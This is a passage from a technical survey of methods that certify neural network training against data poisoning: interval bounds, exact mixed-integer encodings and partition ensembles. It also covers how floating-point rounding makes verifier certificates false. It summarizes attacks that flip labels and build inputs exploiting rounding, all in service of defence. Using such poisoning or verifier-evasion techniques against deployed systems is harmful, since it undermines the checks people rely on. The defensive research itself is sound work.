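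Batch size, the number of examples averaged in each step, made almost no difference. Certified accuracy was 72.5% with batches of 50 and 70.5% with batches of 1,000. The larger batches need only a twentieth as many steps per epoch, so they should have done better if only the number of steps mattered. FullCert allows every training example to change, so averaging over more of them doesn't reduce the effect of the changes.

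### Counting the changed examples

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) introduced the interval version of Abstract Gradient Training. It assumes that an attacker can change at most n training examples, since assuming that the attacker can change all of them would be very strong. The method bounds each example's gradient twice, once with its original data and once with its data changed in the worst permitted way, because adding up the intervals of all the changed gradients would ignore the limit of n. Both bounds allow for the uncertainty in the weights from earlier steps.

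Suppose a batch has four examples, and the upper limits on their gradients for one particular parameter are:

| Example | Original data | Changed data | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| D | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

If only one example can change, the average gradient is highest when B changes. The method adds the largest increase to the sum of the original limits and divides by four, which gives (1.4 + 0.7)/4 = 0.525. If all four could change, the limit would be 0.825. For n changes, the method adds the n largest increases. For the lower limit, it subtracts the n largest decreases.

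The framework also covers removing examples, for instance when people ask a company to delete their data. Removing D, which has the lowest limit, raises the average the most, to (1.0 + 0.5 + 0.2)/3 = 0.567.

Replacement is harder to bound, because an arbitrary new example can have an arbitrarily large gradient. No finite bound is possible unless training itself limits each example's influence. Sosnin and colleagues therefore clip the gradients, which means that they cut every coordinate off at −κ and κ. With κ = 1, the worst replacement removes D and adds an example with a gradient of 1, for an upper limit of (1.0 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 1)/4 = 0.675. The resulting certificate applies only to a model trained with the same clipping. A small κ narrows the bound but can distort training. (In one experiment, Sosnin and colleagues write that increasing κ raised certified accuracy and lowered ordinary accuracy,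 which is hard to reconcile with their formula unless they mean stronger clipping.)

Two simplifications keep the calculation fast but loosen the bounds. The method chooses the worst n examples separately for each parameter. If changing example A affects only one weight and changing example B affects only another, the bound for n = 1 still lets both weights shift at once. The method also allows n changes in every batch, although the certificate covers only n changes across the whole dataset, because an attacker might put them all in one batch and the method doesn't track how many changes earlier batches used.

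### Why large batches and short runs help

If n examples in a batch of b can each change by ε, the changes shift the average by at most nε/b. In the one-parameter example the interval radius becomes:

(nε/b)(1.1ᵗ − 1)

With 100 changed examples in a batch of 10,000, the radius after 100 steps is 1.38 instead of 138. But it still grows exponentially at the same rate, so it reaches about 138 after 48 more steps. Large batches only delay this growth, and the run still has to end before the intervals become too wide to be useful.

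Sosnin and colleagues report that informative guarantees often require larger batches or fewer epochs than usual. In their experiment on handwritten digits, each batch contained all 60,000 training images, so the certified run of three epochs had three updates. They also trained a film review classifier for three epochs, with a batch size of 100,000 for a dataset of 40,000 reviews.

Regression gives some of the best results. Sosnin and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons on about two million measurements of household electricity use, for one epoch in batches of 10,000. The bounds on its mean squared error remained informative even when all 10,000 examples in a batch could change by a small amount. The bounds were looser for wider and deeper networks and tighter for larger batches. A higher learning rate made the error fall faster, but the bounds also loosened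 faster.

The width of the bounds depends on the type of change to the training data as well as the number of changes. For a classifier with 128 hidden neurons on a half-moons dataset, five flipped labels gave bounds about as wide as those from 200 examples with slightly changed features. A flip moves a label from 0 to 1, while a feature moves only by ε. In regression, where labels can also change by small amounts, Sosnin and colleagues found that feature changes widened the bounds more than label changes did. An uncertain feature widens the intervals in both the forward and the backward pass, but an uncertain label enters only in the backward pass.

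Classification with many classes is particularly difficult because interval bounds on the cross-entropy gradient are loose. To classify the ten digits, Sosnin and colleagues first compressed each image to 32 numbers and then trained a linear model. The compression doesn't use the labels, so it is safe when only the labels can change.

Certifying only the last part of training also limits how loose the bounds become. Sosnin and colleagues took a network that distinguished healthy from diseased retinas and fine-tuned its final layers on a disease it hadn't seen. Each batch had 6,000 scans, half of them showing the new disease. The certified accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy until about 600 labels per batch, or 20% of the new scans, could be wrong. When features could be changed instead of labels, it fell below that level at about 500 scans and ε = 0.02. These certificates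 assume that the first stage of training used clean data.

Linear relaxations help less in bounding a training run than in bounding a finished network. CROWN needs the sign of a coefficient to select a neuron's upper or lower line, and that sign can be uncertain when the weights are intervals. In that case, the version of CROWN in Sosnin and colleagues' paper uses a constant instead. This version gave tighter bounds than plain intervals for deeper networks but sometimes looser bounds for wide, shallow ones, so they computed both and kept the tighter limit for each number. The backward pass uses only intervals, because linear bounds on softmax can be very loose.

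Actual attacks shifted the parameters much less than the bounds allowed. On the electricity data, Sosnin and colleagues altered up to 2,000 examples per batch to push selected parameters in chosen directions, and the resulting training paths stayed close to the original one. The attacks were simple heuristics, and stronger ones might have shifted the parameters further, so the gap doesn't measure how loose the bounds are.

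### Ensembles give stronger guarantees

Other methods change what the user trains so that they don't have to bound the training run. Deep partition aggregation, introduced in 2020, divides the dataset into separate parts, trains one model on each and predicts the class with the most votes. A flipped label affects only one model, so it can reduce the winning class's lead by at most two votes. If the winner leads by 600 votes, 299 flipped labels can't change the result, however unstable each model's training is.

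On handwritten digits with flipped labels, this method (DPA) always certified more than intervals (AGT) did. Sosnin and colleagues report "no setting in which AGT outperforms DPA". Intervals did better than randomized smoothing, another alternative, only when few labels were flipped.

The ensemble in this comparison had 3,000 models and took about 20 hours to train, while the interval bounds took a few seconds. Every prediction also requires running all the models, and each model sees only a small part of the data. Sosnin and colleagues add that partitioning can't certify against backdoor attacks, in which the attacker also alters the test input. The main difference is that the ensemble's guarantee covers a new system with its own predictions, whereas interval bounds cover an ordinary model that the user already wants to train, except where clipping is necessary.

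Lorenz and colleagues compared FullCert with BagFlip, a method that trains 1,000 models and gives guarantees that hold with high probability. BagFlip covers arbitrary changes to a few features or labels, and FullCert covers small changes to all the features. Each did well on its own kind of change and poorly on the other, so the comparison doesn't show which is better overall.

Intervals fail most clearly on small datasets, because each changed example makes up a large share of every batch. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* used datasets with 80, 100 and 320 training examples and models with a single linear layer. The existing incomplete methods gave only trivial guarantees in every setting, with a certified accuracy of 0%, but encoding the whole run exactly could still produce useful guarantees.

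## Encoding a training step or a whole run exactly

Intervals do not capture how a gradient depends on its parameter. An exact encoding includes this dependence as a constraint, and a solver finds the smallest and largest value that each parameter can reach. The encoding can cover a single training step, several steps or the whole run. Covering more steps loses less information but usually makes the problem harder to solve.

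### One training step as one program

MIBP-Cert, which Lorenz and colleagues developed after FullCert, encodes one step at a time. The variables are the training data, the current weights, the neurons' outputs, the loss, the gradients and the new weights. The constraints require that:

- each training example stays within its permitted changes
- each current weight stays within its limits from the previous step
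- each layer computes its outputs from its inputs and weights
- the hinge loss and its slope match the network's output
- the gradients follow the rules of backpropagation
- each new weight equals the old weight minus the step size times its gradient

The solver minimizes and then maximizes each new weight under these constraints, so a network with 102 parameters needs 204 optimizations per step. Each one is a mixed-integer bilinear program. The integers are on/off variables that describe the ReLUs and the hinge loss, and "bilinear" refers to products of two unknowns, such as a weight and a neuron's output. Smooth activations need a relaxation. Lorenz and colleagues, for example, bound the sigmoid on [0, 1] between the lines 0.25x + 0.48 and 0.25x + 0.5. More line segments would make the bounds tighter.

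They illustrate the method with the two-input network from the earlier discussion of widening intervals. Written with its weights, it is:

x₅ = ReLU(w₁₁x₁ + w₂₁x₂), x₆ = ReLU(w₁₂x₁ + w₂₂x₂)

x₇ = w₅x₅ + w₆x₆

At the start, w₂₂ and w₅ are −1 and the other weights are 1. Both inputs lie in [0, 2], and the slope of the hinge loss is −1 for all of them. With a step size of 0.1, three of the new weights are:

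w₁₁ = 1 − 0.1x₁

w₂₁ = 1 − 0.1x₂

w₅ = −1 + 0.1(x₁ + x₂)

The solver therefore bounds w₁₁ and w₂₁ within [0.8, 1] and w₅ within [−1, −0.6]. Interval arithmetic gives the same bounds for all six weights, so the exact program's bounds are no tighter in this first step.

An exact encoding gives tighter bounds than interval arithmetic once the weights are uncertain. In the previous section's two-weight network, interval arithmetic widened the range of w by 50%, whereas an exact program returns the true range, which is slightly narrower than before the step.

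After each step, MIBP-Cert keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each weight. In the example, w₁₁, w₂₁ and w₅ always add up to 1, whatever the data. The next step's program doesn't include this relation, so it allows any sum from 0.6 to 1.4. Passing the constraints on to the next step would encode the whole run exactly, but Lorenz and colleagues consider this computationally infeasible. They cite a proof that computing tight bounds on the final model is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, which probably makes it harder than verifying a finished network.

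To certify a prediction, the solver minimizes the difference between one class's logit and each other class's logit over the final bounds on the weights. If no class is guaranteed to have the highest logit, the method abstains.

### Results on small datasets

Lorenz and colleagues compared MIBP-Cert on Two-Moons with FullCert and with the method of Sosnin and colleagues, which combines intervals and CROWN. The table shows certified accuracy in percent:

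| ε | Intervals and CROWN | FullCert | MIBP-Cert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83.8 | 83.9 | 83.3 |
| 0.001 | 82.3 | 82.2 | 82.0 |
| 0.01 | 69.0 | 71.5 | 81.4 |

At the two smaller radii, the looser bounds are already good enough, and MIBP-Cert scores slightly lower. At a radius of 0.01, it scores about 10 points higher than FullCert and 12 higher than the method using intervals and CROWN. The second comparison is fairer because Lorenz and colleagues trained new models for it in an equivalent setting, whereas the FullCert figures come from the FullCert paper, which used 1,000 training points rather than the 100 used for MIBP-Cert.

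They also report a standard deviation of 0.06 at ε = 0.01, compared with 11.2 for FullCert, and interpret the much smaller figure as a sign of stable training. The units probably differ. With 200 test points, each prediction changes the score by 0.5 percentage points, so a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points would mean that nearly every run had exactly the same score. If 0.06 is a fraction, it equals 6 percentage points, about half of FullCert's figure.

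Results on two standard datasets show the same pattern. Iris contains measurements of flowers from three species, and Breast Cancer Wisconsin contains 30 measurements per tumour.

| Dataset | ε | FullCert (%) | MIBP-Cert (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, two species | 0.1 | 88 | 100 |
| Iris, two species | 0.2 | 76 | 92 |
| Iris, two species | 0.3 | 20 | 40 |
| Iris, three species | 0.01 | 68 | 72 |
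| Iris, three species | 0.02 | 64 | 68 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.001 | 83 | 94 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.01 | 38 | 51 |

The Iris test sets have only 25 flowers, so each 4-point difference in the three-species results comes from a single flower. The gains on Breast Cancer, which has 100 test cases, are more convincing.

A program can also describe uncertainty that intervals can't. Lorenz and colleagues used a survey of 714 adults over 50, with 14 categorical answers per person, to predict how often people visit a doctor. Some respondents declined to answer questions about their mental health. The program represents each possible answer by a variable that must be 0 or 1, and requires exactly one of them to be 1. Intervals would let them all be 1 at once.

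| Assumption about the training data | Predictions that can't change (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All answers are accurate | 100.0 | 56.3 |
| Missing mental health answers could be anything | 98.6 | 56.3 |
| Any missing answer could be anything | 95.8 | 53.5 |
| People may overstate their mental health by one level | 91.5 | 50.7 |

The last row leaves 6 of the 71 test predictions (8.5%) uncertified. Lorenz and colleagues write that optimistic answers "can alter" these predictions, but the bounds show only that the method couldn't rule this out, because the boxes between steps may include weights that no version of the survey would produce.

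The extra precision takes a lot of computation. On Two-Moons at ε = 0.0001, MIBP-Cert has no advantage over plain intervals, yet it needed 19 seconds per epoch compared with their 0.014. Lorenz and colleagues write that training time corresponds roughly to the number of parameters, but their measurements show faster growth. At ε = 0.01, the first epoch took 0.75 seconds for a network with 27 parameters and 27.7 seconds for one with 152, which is 37 times as long for 5.6 times as many parameters.

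The number of branches that the solver explored in the first two steps depended on the batch size and the radius:

| Batch size | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 36 |
| 100 | 116 | 174,552 |

These branch counts are far below the theoretical limit. With 20 hidden neurons, two classes and 100 examples, a step has about 2,200 on/off variables, so there are about 2²²⁰⁰ combinations. But with the larger batch, a tenfold increase in ε multiplied the number of branches by about 1,500, and later steps tend to be harder because the bounds on the weights are wider.

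### Exact steps can still diverge

Lorenz and colleagues argue that training remains stable with MIBP-Cert, avoiding the divergence they found with intervals. Its exact encoding pairs each parameter value with its own gradient. For a convex loss, the product (θ − θ\*)g therefore always has the sign that FullCert's convergence argument requires, even when the possible parameters and optima overlap.

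The argument applies to each parameter vector as it moves, but not to the box that replaces the results. The previous section's linear model with three features shows the difference, this time with a mean product of 0.9 for each pair instead of 0.8. The step size is again 0.1, and the squared loss is convex. Its curvature matrix has 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 everywhere else, so one step multiplies any deviation from the optimum by this matrix:

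| | Old θ₁ | Old θ₂ | Old θ₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| New θ₁ | 0.90 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| New θ₂ | −0.09 | 0.90 | −0.09 |
| New θ₃ | −0.09 | −0.09 | 0.90 |

The eigenvalues are 0.72, 0.99 and 0.99, so ordinary training shrinks every deviation.

Suppose the data is uncertain only at the beginning, which leaves each parameter uncertain by r in either direction. The largest deviation that θ₁ can have after the next step comes from the corner (r, −r, −r):

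0.90r + 0.09r + 0.09r = 1.08r

This is the exact maximum, and it is the same for the other two parameters. The new box therefore has radius 1.08r, and the next step starts from its corners. After 100 steps the radius is 1.08¹⁰⁰r, or about 2,200r, while the true deviation of each parameter is less than 0.49r.

The convexity argument holds for individual points. The corner (r, −r, −r) starts 1.73r from the optimum and moves to (1.08r, −0.9r, −0.9r), which is 1.67r away. But the corners of the new box are 1.87r away, and no point of the old box can reach them.

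Smaller steps don't help. A step size of 0.01 reduces the growth to 0.8% per step, but training needs about ten times as many steps, and after 1,000 steps the radius has grown about 2,900-fold. To keep the boxes from growing, the absolute values in each row of the matrix must add up to at most 1. For small steps, each parameter's own curvature must therefore be at least as large as the sum of its interactions with the others. Here the curvature is 1 and the interactions add up to 1.8, so convexity alone doesn't keep the boxes from growing.

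Describing the same uncertainty with limits on θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃ and on the differences between the parameters would also solve the problem, because each exact step would shrink the range of the sum by 28% and the ranges of the differences by 1%. The Abstract Gradient Training framework of Sosnin and colleagues allows such limits, although someone has to choose useful combinations of parameters.

Lorenz and colleagues report no divergence in practice. Their Two-Moons runs usually lasted 5 to 10 epochs, with all 100 training points in one batch, and so had only 5 to 10 steps. At 8% growth per step, the radius would slightly more than double in ten steps, too little to look like divergence. The experiments therefore show that exact steps work well in short runs, but provide little evidence about long ones.

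### Encoding several steps at once

The boxes do less harm if each program covers more steps. In the three-parameter example, the radius after 100 steps, as a multiple of r, would be:

| Steps per program | Radius after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,200 |
| 5 | 41 |
| 10 | 5.9 |
| 20 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.49 |

Sosnin and colleagues tested this approach, which they call a rolling horizon, on a half-moons dataset with 128 training points. They trained a linear classifier with cubic features and 10 parameters for 14 batches, using hinge loss and assuming an attacker could flip one label. They measured the total width of the bounds, which is the sum of the differences between each parameter's upper and lower limits. Plain intervals gave a width of 339.7 in 2.2 seconds.

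The exact program has two features that make it hard to solve, and the experiment relaxed them separately and together. Relaxing the choices means that every on/off variable can take any value between 0 and 1. An attacker with one flip could then flip a tenth of each of ten labels. Relaxing the products means replacing each product of two unknowns with McCormick constraints. Each cell below gives the total width, followed by the runtime in seconds:

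| Steps per program | Both relaxed | Choices relaxed | Products relaxed | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 311.3 (66) | 296.4 (4,418) | 207.5 (355) | 198.5 (290) |
| 3 | 275.4 (60) | 244.8 (28,954) | 78.2 (37,849) | 79.0 (54,192) |
| 5 | 243.7 (86) | 233.5 (30,689) | 55.8 (58,724) | 52.2 (54,634) |
| 7 | 228.5 (105) | 220.7 (25,170) | 65.5 (66,705) | 65.1 (67,847) |
| 14 (whole run) | 207.7 (157) | 201.9 (33,157) | 16.6 (9,020) | 15.3 (3,240) |

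Encoding each step exactly cut the width of the interval bounds by 42%, and encoding the whole run exactly cut it by 95%. Most of the looseness in the single-step bounds therefore came from information lost between steps. The boxes passed from one step to the next don't record how the parameters are related. They also don't record which label the attacker flipped, so each new program allows a different label to be flipped.

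Relaxing the products made little difference, while relaxing the choices left the bounds very wide. With choices relaxed, even a program for the whole run was looser than exact single steps. This ranking may not hold for deeper networks, because a linear model with fixed features contains few products of unknowns. (Relaxing the products can also make the program much larger, since each one needs its own variable for every example and step. By the growth rates that Sosnin and colleagues give, a network with two layers of 100 neurons, trained for 100 steps on batches of 100, would have roughly 4 million continuous variables with exact products and 200 million with relaxed ones.)

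In the last column, programs with seven steps gave wider bounds than programs with five, probably because of time limits. The solver had 3,600 seconds for each minimum or maximum, and whenever it runs out of time, the next program starts from a loose bound. The same effect appears in the row for three steps, where the bounds with relaxed products are narrower than the exact ones, which would be impossible if the solver had finished every problem.

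The whole run was easier to solve than its two halves. Its 20 problems took 3,240 seconds in total, so none of them reached the limit. This is probably because the whole run starts from known weights, so the flipped label determines everything that follows. The second half of a divided run starts from a box of ten uncertain weights, and the solver has to account for every combination of their values.

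Sosnin and colleagues checked the whole-run bounds by training the model on every dataset with one flipped label. Each bound was exact, because at least one flip reached it. For a single flip, this check takes only 128 training runs and is faster than solving the program. It soon becomes impractical with more flips, since five flips give about 265 million combinations.

### Adding the test points

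Exact limits on each final parameter still leave some looseness, because the box they form allows all the parameters to reach their limits together, even though different limits may require different flips. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) removes this box by including the test points in the program. The solver searches for the permitted dataset whose trained model misclassifies the most test points.

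The combined program requires a single altered dataset to cause all the errors. Suppose an attacker can flip one training label and the test set has two points, A and B. One flip would change the prediction for A, a different flip would change it for B, and no single flip would change both. Certifying the points separately gives a certified accuracy of 0%, because the attacker could change either prediction. The combined program gives the true worst case, 50%.

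The solver finds altered datasets that are real attacks, which give a lower bound on the worst-case number of errors, and proves upper bounds that hold for all attacks. For example, it might run out of time after finding an attack that causes 6 errors on 40 test points and proving that no attack can cause more than 9. Certified accuracy would then be 31/40, or 77.5%, and the true worst-case accuracy would be between 77.5% and 85%. Given enough time, the two bounds meet and the result is exact, so the method is complete as well as sound.

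Even for an exact method, the encoding affects how large the bounding constants must be. If an attacker can replace training examples with arbitrary ones, the obvious program lets every example lie anywhere in the permitted domain, so it needs large constants for all of them, including those the attacker leaves alone. If a weight lies between 0.4 and 0.6, a known feature of 1.2 contributes between 0.48 and 0.72 to the neuron's sum, while an arbitrary feature in [−5, 5] contributes between −3 and 3. *Exact Certification* therefore keeps the original examples fixed and adds a few separate examples for the attacker. On/off variables select which original gradients the attacker's gradients replace. With 80 training examples and 8 replacements, only the 8 added examples need the large constants for arbitrary data.

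A second addition, a heuristic, speeds up the search for attacks. In a standard search, the solver treats the weights as unknowns, although the training data determines them completely. The heuristic changes which examples are altered, retrains many models at once on a GPU, and passes any stronger attack to the solver. On Iris with 8 replacements, this greatly reduced the time to prove that the best attack was optimal.

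Each of the experiments, all on linear models, had an hour of solving time:

- On half-moons data with 100 training points, the solver proved the worst case for up to five flipped labels. With six or more, it still returned a valid certificate but couldn't prove that it was exact.
- On a diabetes dataset with 320 training examples, the solver found the optimal way to disrupt training by changing 50 of the numerical labels by up to 0.5. The training loss then oscillated instead of settling.

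Simple enumeration could account for most of the exact results on half-moons, which makes them less impressive. A budget of four flips allows about 4 million possible datasets, and the paper notes that the retraining heuristic can check all of them for budgets of about this size. A budget of five flips allows about 79 million.

Like the interval methods and MIBP-Cert, the exact method assumes fixed starting weights and a fixed order of examples, so its certificate doesn't cover the same model retrained with a different random seed. A replacement example must take the original's place in its batch. The attacker may know everything about the training run but can change only the data, and any new examples must come from a bounded domain.

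### Attempts to reach larger models

To make the programs more practical, Lorenz and colleagues propose using exact bounds selectively and faster approximations elsewhere, while Sosnin and colleagues propose bounding each training example's gradient in a separate program. This second approach would create many more programs, but they would be small and could be solved in parallel. However, they would no longer encode the fact that all the examples in a batch use the same weights.

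Later work has reached larger models by using bounds that take less computation than exact encodings. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) certifies the training of classification heads on top of large language models. It uses Abstract Gradient Training, which relies mostly on intervals or CROWN.

Their aim is to bound the generalization gap, the difference between a model's average loss on new data and on its training data. If replacing one training example can change the loss only slightly, the expected gap is small. A training-run certificate can bound that change for the dataset at hand, but the theory needs a statement about datasets in general. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker therefore also bound the change for datasets that differ from the observed one in k examples, and multiply each result by e^(−βk), so that distant datasets count less.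 The largest of these discounted values, B, gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ for a dataset of n examples:

expected gap ≤ B × exp(β√(n ln(1/δ)/2) + nβ²/8)

With β = 1/√n and δ = 0.05, the exponential factor is about 3.9 for any n. The discount also reduces the effect of loose certificates for distant datasets. With 10,000 examples, β is 0.01, so a bound for datasets that differ in 500 examples is scaled to less than 1% of its value.

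Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker report bounds that are orders of magnitude tighter than those from other sound computational methods. The bounds are finite only if the certified parameter set is bounded, which the method checks for each training run.

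## When rounding makes a finite bound false

Most of the bounds so far assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so a bound that is finite and correct on paper can still be false for the numbers a computer produces. Unlike overflow in softmax, this failure can't be seen in the output, because the wrong result looks like any other number.

### One sum, two answers

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so the numbers it can represent near 100,000,000 are 8 apart. Suppose a program computes:

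(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000

It can't store 100,000,001, so it rounds the first sum to 100,000,000, and the final result is 0. A different order gives the correct answer, 1:

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1

Rounding normally changes the result of one operation by at most one part in 2²⁴, or about 0.000006%. An error of 1 in 100,000,000 is within that limit, and it becomes serious only when a subtraction cancels the large part of the number but not the error.

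A neuron that adds up thousands of products can lose accuracy in the same way. The network's formula doesn't specify the order of the additions. That order depends on the software library and the chip, and on a GPU it can change from one run to the next.

### Rounding outward

Interval arithmetic can account for rounding error by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. In the example, 100,000,001 lies between the representable numbers 100,000,000 and 100,000,008, so these become the limits of the first sum. Subtracting 100,000,000 gives [0, 8], which contains both the exact answer and the rounded one.

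This widens the interval, so a verifier that has to prove the result is at least 0.5 would now return "unknown". In 64-bit arithmetic both steps are exact and the interval is [1, 1], so a verifier can often keep the extra width small by using more digits than the network.

Outward rounding can also be slow, because the processor has to keep switching between rounding down and rounding up. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research agency CEA, uses outward rounding on CPUs. Tsao and Talbot (2026) point out in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* that PyRAT's GPU version can't guarantee its bounds hold despite rounding errors, because it relies on PyTorch, which doesn't let a program choose the rounding direction.

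### The network on paper and the network on a chip

Outward rounding guarantees that the interval contains the result of exact arithmetic, but users need it to contain the output of the network they run. If the verifier computes the example in the second order, every step is exact and it returns [1, 1]. If the deployed network adds in the first order, it outputs 0, so the proof that the output is at least 0.5 holds in exact arithmetic but not for that network.

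Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical from practical soundness in *No Soundness in the Real World*. A verifier is theoretically sound if it correctly bounds the network's exact output, and practically sound if it correctly bounds the output that the deployed network computes. The paper proves that interval analysis and its variants can be theoretically sound but not practically sound.

If the verifier and the network use the same number format and the same order of operations, outward rounding gives bounds that contain the deployed network's result, because rounding to the nearest number never gives a result outside the range between rounding down and rounding up. But a sum of ten numbers can be grouped in more than 34 million ways, and the grouping the hardware will use may not be known during verification. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness therefore takes much more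 computation than theoretical soundness.

They also tested several well-known verifiers on networks whose behaviour depended on the order or precision of the arithmetic. All were vulnerable, so none was practically sound. Like those in the earlier work by Zombori and colleagues, these networks were designed to mislead verifiers, so the tests don't show how often a certificate fails on an ordinary network.

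### Certified images that fail

Rounding can make a certificate false even for an ordinary network if the attacker may choose the image. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, trained robust networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and checked them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses Gurobi. They ran the same networks with five versions of the convolution operation, two on CPUs and three on GPUs. For each version, they found an image that MIPVerify had certified and changed it within the permitted limits so that the network predicted a different class.

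Jia and Rinard argue from continuity that such images exist. As one input is gradually changed from an image that the network classifies robustly into one that it assigns to a different class, the worst-case margin goes from positive to negative without jumps. Somewhere on the way, the margin is positive but smaller than any rounding error. An exact verifier should certify that input, but rounding can then reverse the prediction for some permitted change. They found such inputs by adjusting the brightness of ordinary test images until the verifier could only just certify them.

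Rounding also made the outputs fluctuate erratically when a single pixel changed by at most a millionth, even though no ReLU switched on or off. The five versions had different rounding errors, so each needed its own search.

CROWN is an incomplete verifier, and its bounds usually leave some slack that could absorb rounding error. Jia and Rinard still made it give wrong results, but they had to choose the network as well as the input. They conclude that tuning a verifier's parameters can't solve the problem and that verifiers must model rounding exactly or conservatively. Alternatively, designers can use quantized networks, which compute with whole numbers and avoid floating-point rounding.

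### Adding an error term to a Lipschitz certificate

A verifier doesn't need to check every order of addition separately. For a sum of n numbers, the rounding error in any order is at most about:

(n − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ × (sum of the numbers' absolute values)

In the opening example this is about 24, so every order must give a result between −23 and 25. The bound is loose but takes almost no computation.

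Murray uses a bound of this kind to make Lipschitz certificates sound for floating-point networks. The computed network has no Lipschitz constant at all, because rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The certificate therefore keeps the constant of the exact network and treats rounding separately. Let m be the computed margin at the input, L the exact margin's Lipschitz constant and ε the radius. The certifier checks that:

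m − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

E₁ limits the difference between the computed and exact margins at the original input, and E₂ limits it at the changed input. The exact margin can fall by at most Lε within the radius. With m = 1 and L = 2, the certified radius would be 0.5 without rounding, but it is 0.45 if E₁ + E₂ = 0.1.

The certifier finds these limits layer by layer. If D is the largest possible deviation of the computed values from the exact ones, then:

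new D = α × old D + β

Here α is approximately the norm of the layer's weight matrix, and β is the rounding error the layer adds, which grows with the number of inputs and the size of the values. The certifier also checks that no layer can overflow. Merging the last layer into differences between logits doesn't reduce the rounding error, because the network computes each logit separately and their errors may not cancel.

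The resulting bounds can be much larger than the real errors. Before a network is in use, Murray tightens them by also running it in 64-bit arithmetic and comparing the results, which measures the error at the original input almost exactly. Nobody can measure the error at every changed input, but the 64-bit run also gives smaller limits on the values inside the network, and these reduce E₂.

The table shows the percentage of test inputs that Murray's certifier certified for networks running in 32-bit arithmetic. EMNIST contains handwritten characters, and HIGGS contains measurements from particle physics.

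| Dataset | Ignoring rounding | Worst-case errors | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| FashionMNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |
| HIGGS | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

The large loss on CIFAR-10 comes from the size of the input relative to the perturbation. Network size doesn't explain it, since the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses only about one point. Rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers being added, while Lε grows with the radius. The largest permitted input is about 207 times as long as the radius on CIFAR-10 and 35 times on EMNIST. On average, the error terms equal 109% of Lε on CIFAR-10 and 8% on EMNIST, so a typical CIFAR-10 image needs about twice the margin it would need in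 exact arithmetic.

The number format matters even more. In 64-bit arithmetic, accounting for rounding eliminated no certificates on any of the networks, but in 16-bit arithmetic the certifier could not certify anything.

Rounding in the certifier itself is a separate problem, because it could lead to an underestimate of L and so a false certificate. Murray uses Gram iteration, which approaches a matrix's norm from above. Each step multiplies the matrix by its own transpose, which squares the norm. The square root of the sum of the result's squared entries is an upper bound on its norm, and taking the corresponding root gives a bound for the original matrix. For a matrix with 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the bounds after zero, one and two steps are 2.236, 2.031 and 2.001, and the true norm is 2. An earlier certifier did this with exact fractions, which took tens of hours for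 the CIFAR-10 network. Murray's version uses 64-bit numbers, adds a proven limit on their rounding error, and takes 19.5 seconds.

Murray checked the theory with the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier is a separate Python program that hasn't been checked this way. The theory also doesn't cover special hardware operations or activations that round, such as the sigmoid.

### Other verifiers that allow for rounding

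GPUPoly, a GPU version of DeepPoly, accounts for rounding by attaching an error to each product in its linear relaxation, and these errors compound through the width and depth of the network. In Murray's tests, its certified accuracy fell from 49.43% in exact arithmetic to 17.49% for a 32-bit network on FashionMNIST, and from 41.26% to 3.00% on CIFAR-10. Even these figures omit some of the rounding. GPUPoly's own 32-bit mode certified almost nothing on four of the five networks. The comparison probably favours Murray's certifier, because the networks were trained for Lipschitz certification, but it shows that accounting for rounding can make a useful bound trivial.

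*Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) includes rounding in a mixed-integer program. Such an encoding replaces the equation for a neuron's input with a small interval around the exact value, wide enough to contain every possible rounded result. The solver then searches over the rounding errors as well as the inputs. The paper's tool, FMIPVerify, improved on MIPVerify for floating-point networks, but according to Murray its tests used images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels and networks about a tenth the size of Murray's.

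Another option is to treat the network as ordinary software. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) translates networks into C and checks them with program verification tools, which can model each floating-point operation exactly. Murray reports that the tools solved few of the benchmark's problems, whose networks had at most 170,000 parameters.

Tsao and Talbot use continuous constraint programming, a way of solving equations and inequalities with outward-rounded intervals. Their solver, JET, searches for a counterexample. It passes limits forward from the inputs and backward from the outputs. For example, if x = y + z, with x in [0, 1] and z in [2, 3], y must lie in [−3, −1]. If a variable has no possible values left, the solver discards that box of inputs. Otherwise, it tests the midpoint as a possible counterexample and splits the box in two. The method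 needs no on/off variable for a ReLU, so there is no constant M to choose.

Tsao and Talbot tested JET on 9 of the 100 problems in SAT ReLU, a benchmark with known answers. They gave each verifier five minutes per problem and switched off the attacks that some tools run before attempting a proof.

| Verifier | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, processor | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN, GPU | 0 | 1 | 8 |
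| PyRAT, processor (outward rounding) | 1 | 0 | 8 |
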